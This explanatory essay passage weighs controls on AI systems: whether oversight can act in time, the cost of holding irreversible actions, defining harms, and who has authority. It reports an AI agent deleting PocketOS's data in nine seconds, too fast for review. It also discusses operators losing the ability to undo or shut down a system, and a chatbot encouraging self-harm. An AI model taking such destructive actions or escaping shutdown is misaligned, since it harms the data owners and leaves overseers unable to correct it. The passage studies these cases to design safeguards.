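A procedural control can work only if people act in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) formally requires oversight to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the AI system can carry it out. An agent deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds, too fast for any reviewer to stop it. In another case, officials had time to recheck a false report about a ship's cargo.

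An organisation can tolerate more mistakes if it can reverse them. Suppose it costs $50 to hold an action for checking, and an irreversible wrong action costs $1 million. Holding every such action saves money on average if more than one in 20,000 is wrong. If a backup reduces the loss to $500, more than one in ten would have to be wrong. An organisation can therefore be justified in putting a hard limit on irreversible actions even when mistakes are rare, while it can often allow reversible ones and review them later. The ability to reverse actions also needs protection. If operators lose the ability to undo a system's changes or shut it down, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* would require them to restore it before the system continues with safety-relevant actions.

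Engineers also need to know exactly what they are trying to prevent. Liberati and colleagues suggest strict limits where staff can define good care precisely, and monitoring and adaptation where conditions keep changing. Similarly, a hard limit suits an AI action that engineers can specify exactly, and a filter suits a danger that people can recognise from examples. If people disagree about what counts as harm, as they do about fairness in hiring, they have to agree on a definition before software can enforce it.

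The last condition is who has authority over the system. A company that wants to protect its own database can restrict its agents without asking anyone. The maker of an app for fake nude images does not want to block them, so protection has to begin with a law or a platform that refuses to carry the app. This fits Perez's finding that most unstopped harms lacked a legal remedy, while most physical ones lacked technology. Reviewers inside a company also need authority. Kroll and colleagues argue that the organisation should agree in advance that certain concerns will settle a decision, so staff don't have to win the same argument each time.

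These conditions can favour different controls in the same case. A chatbot that encourages self-harm can do irreversible damage, which favours an automatic safeguard. But Ziosi and colleagues note that harm often builds up over months of separate conversations, and a filter that checks one message at a time may miss it. Software could look for patterns across conversations and pause the chat while a trained person decides what to do. If that doesn't work well enough, the company can still choose elimination and stop offering the chatbot to the people most at risk.
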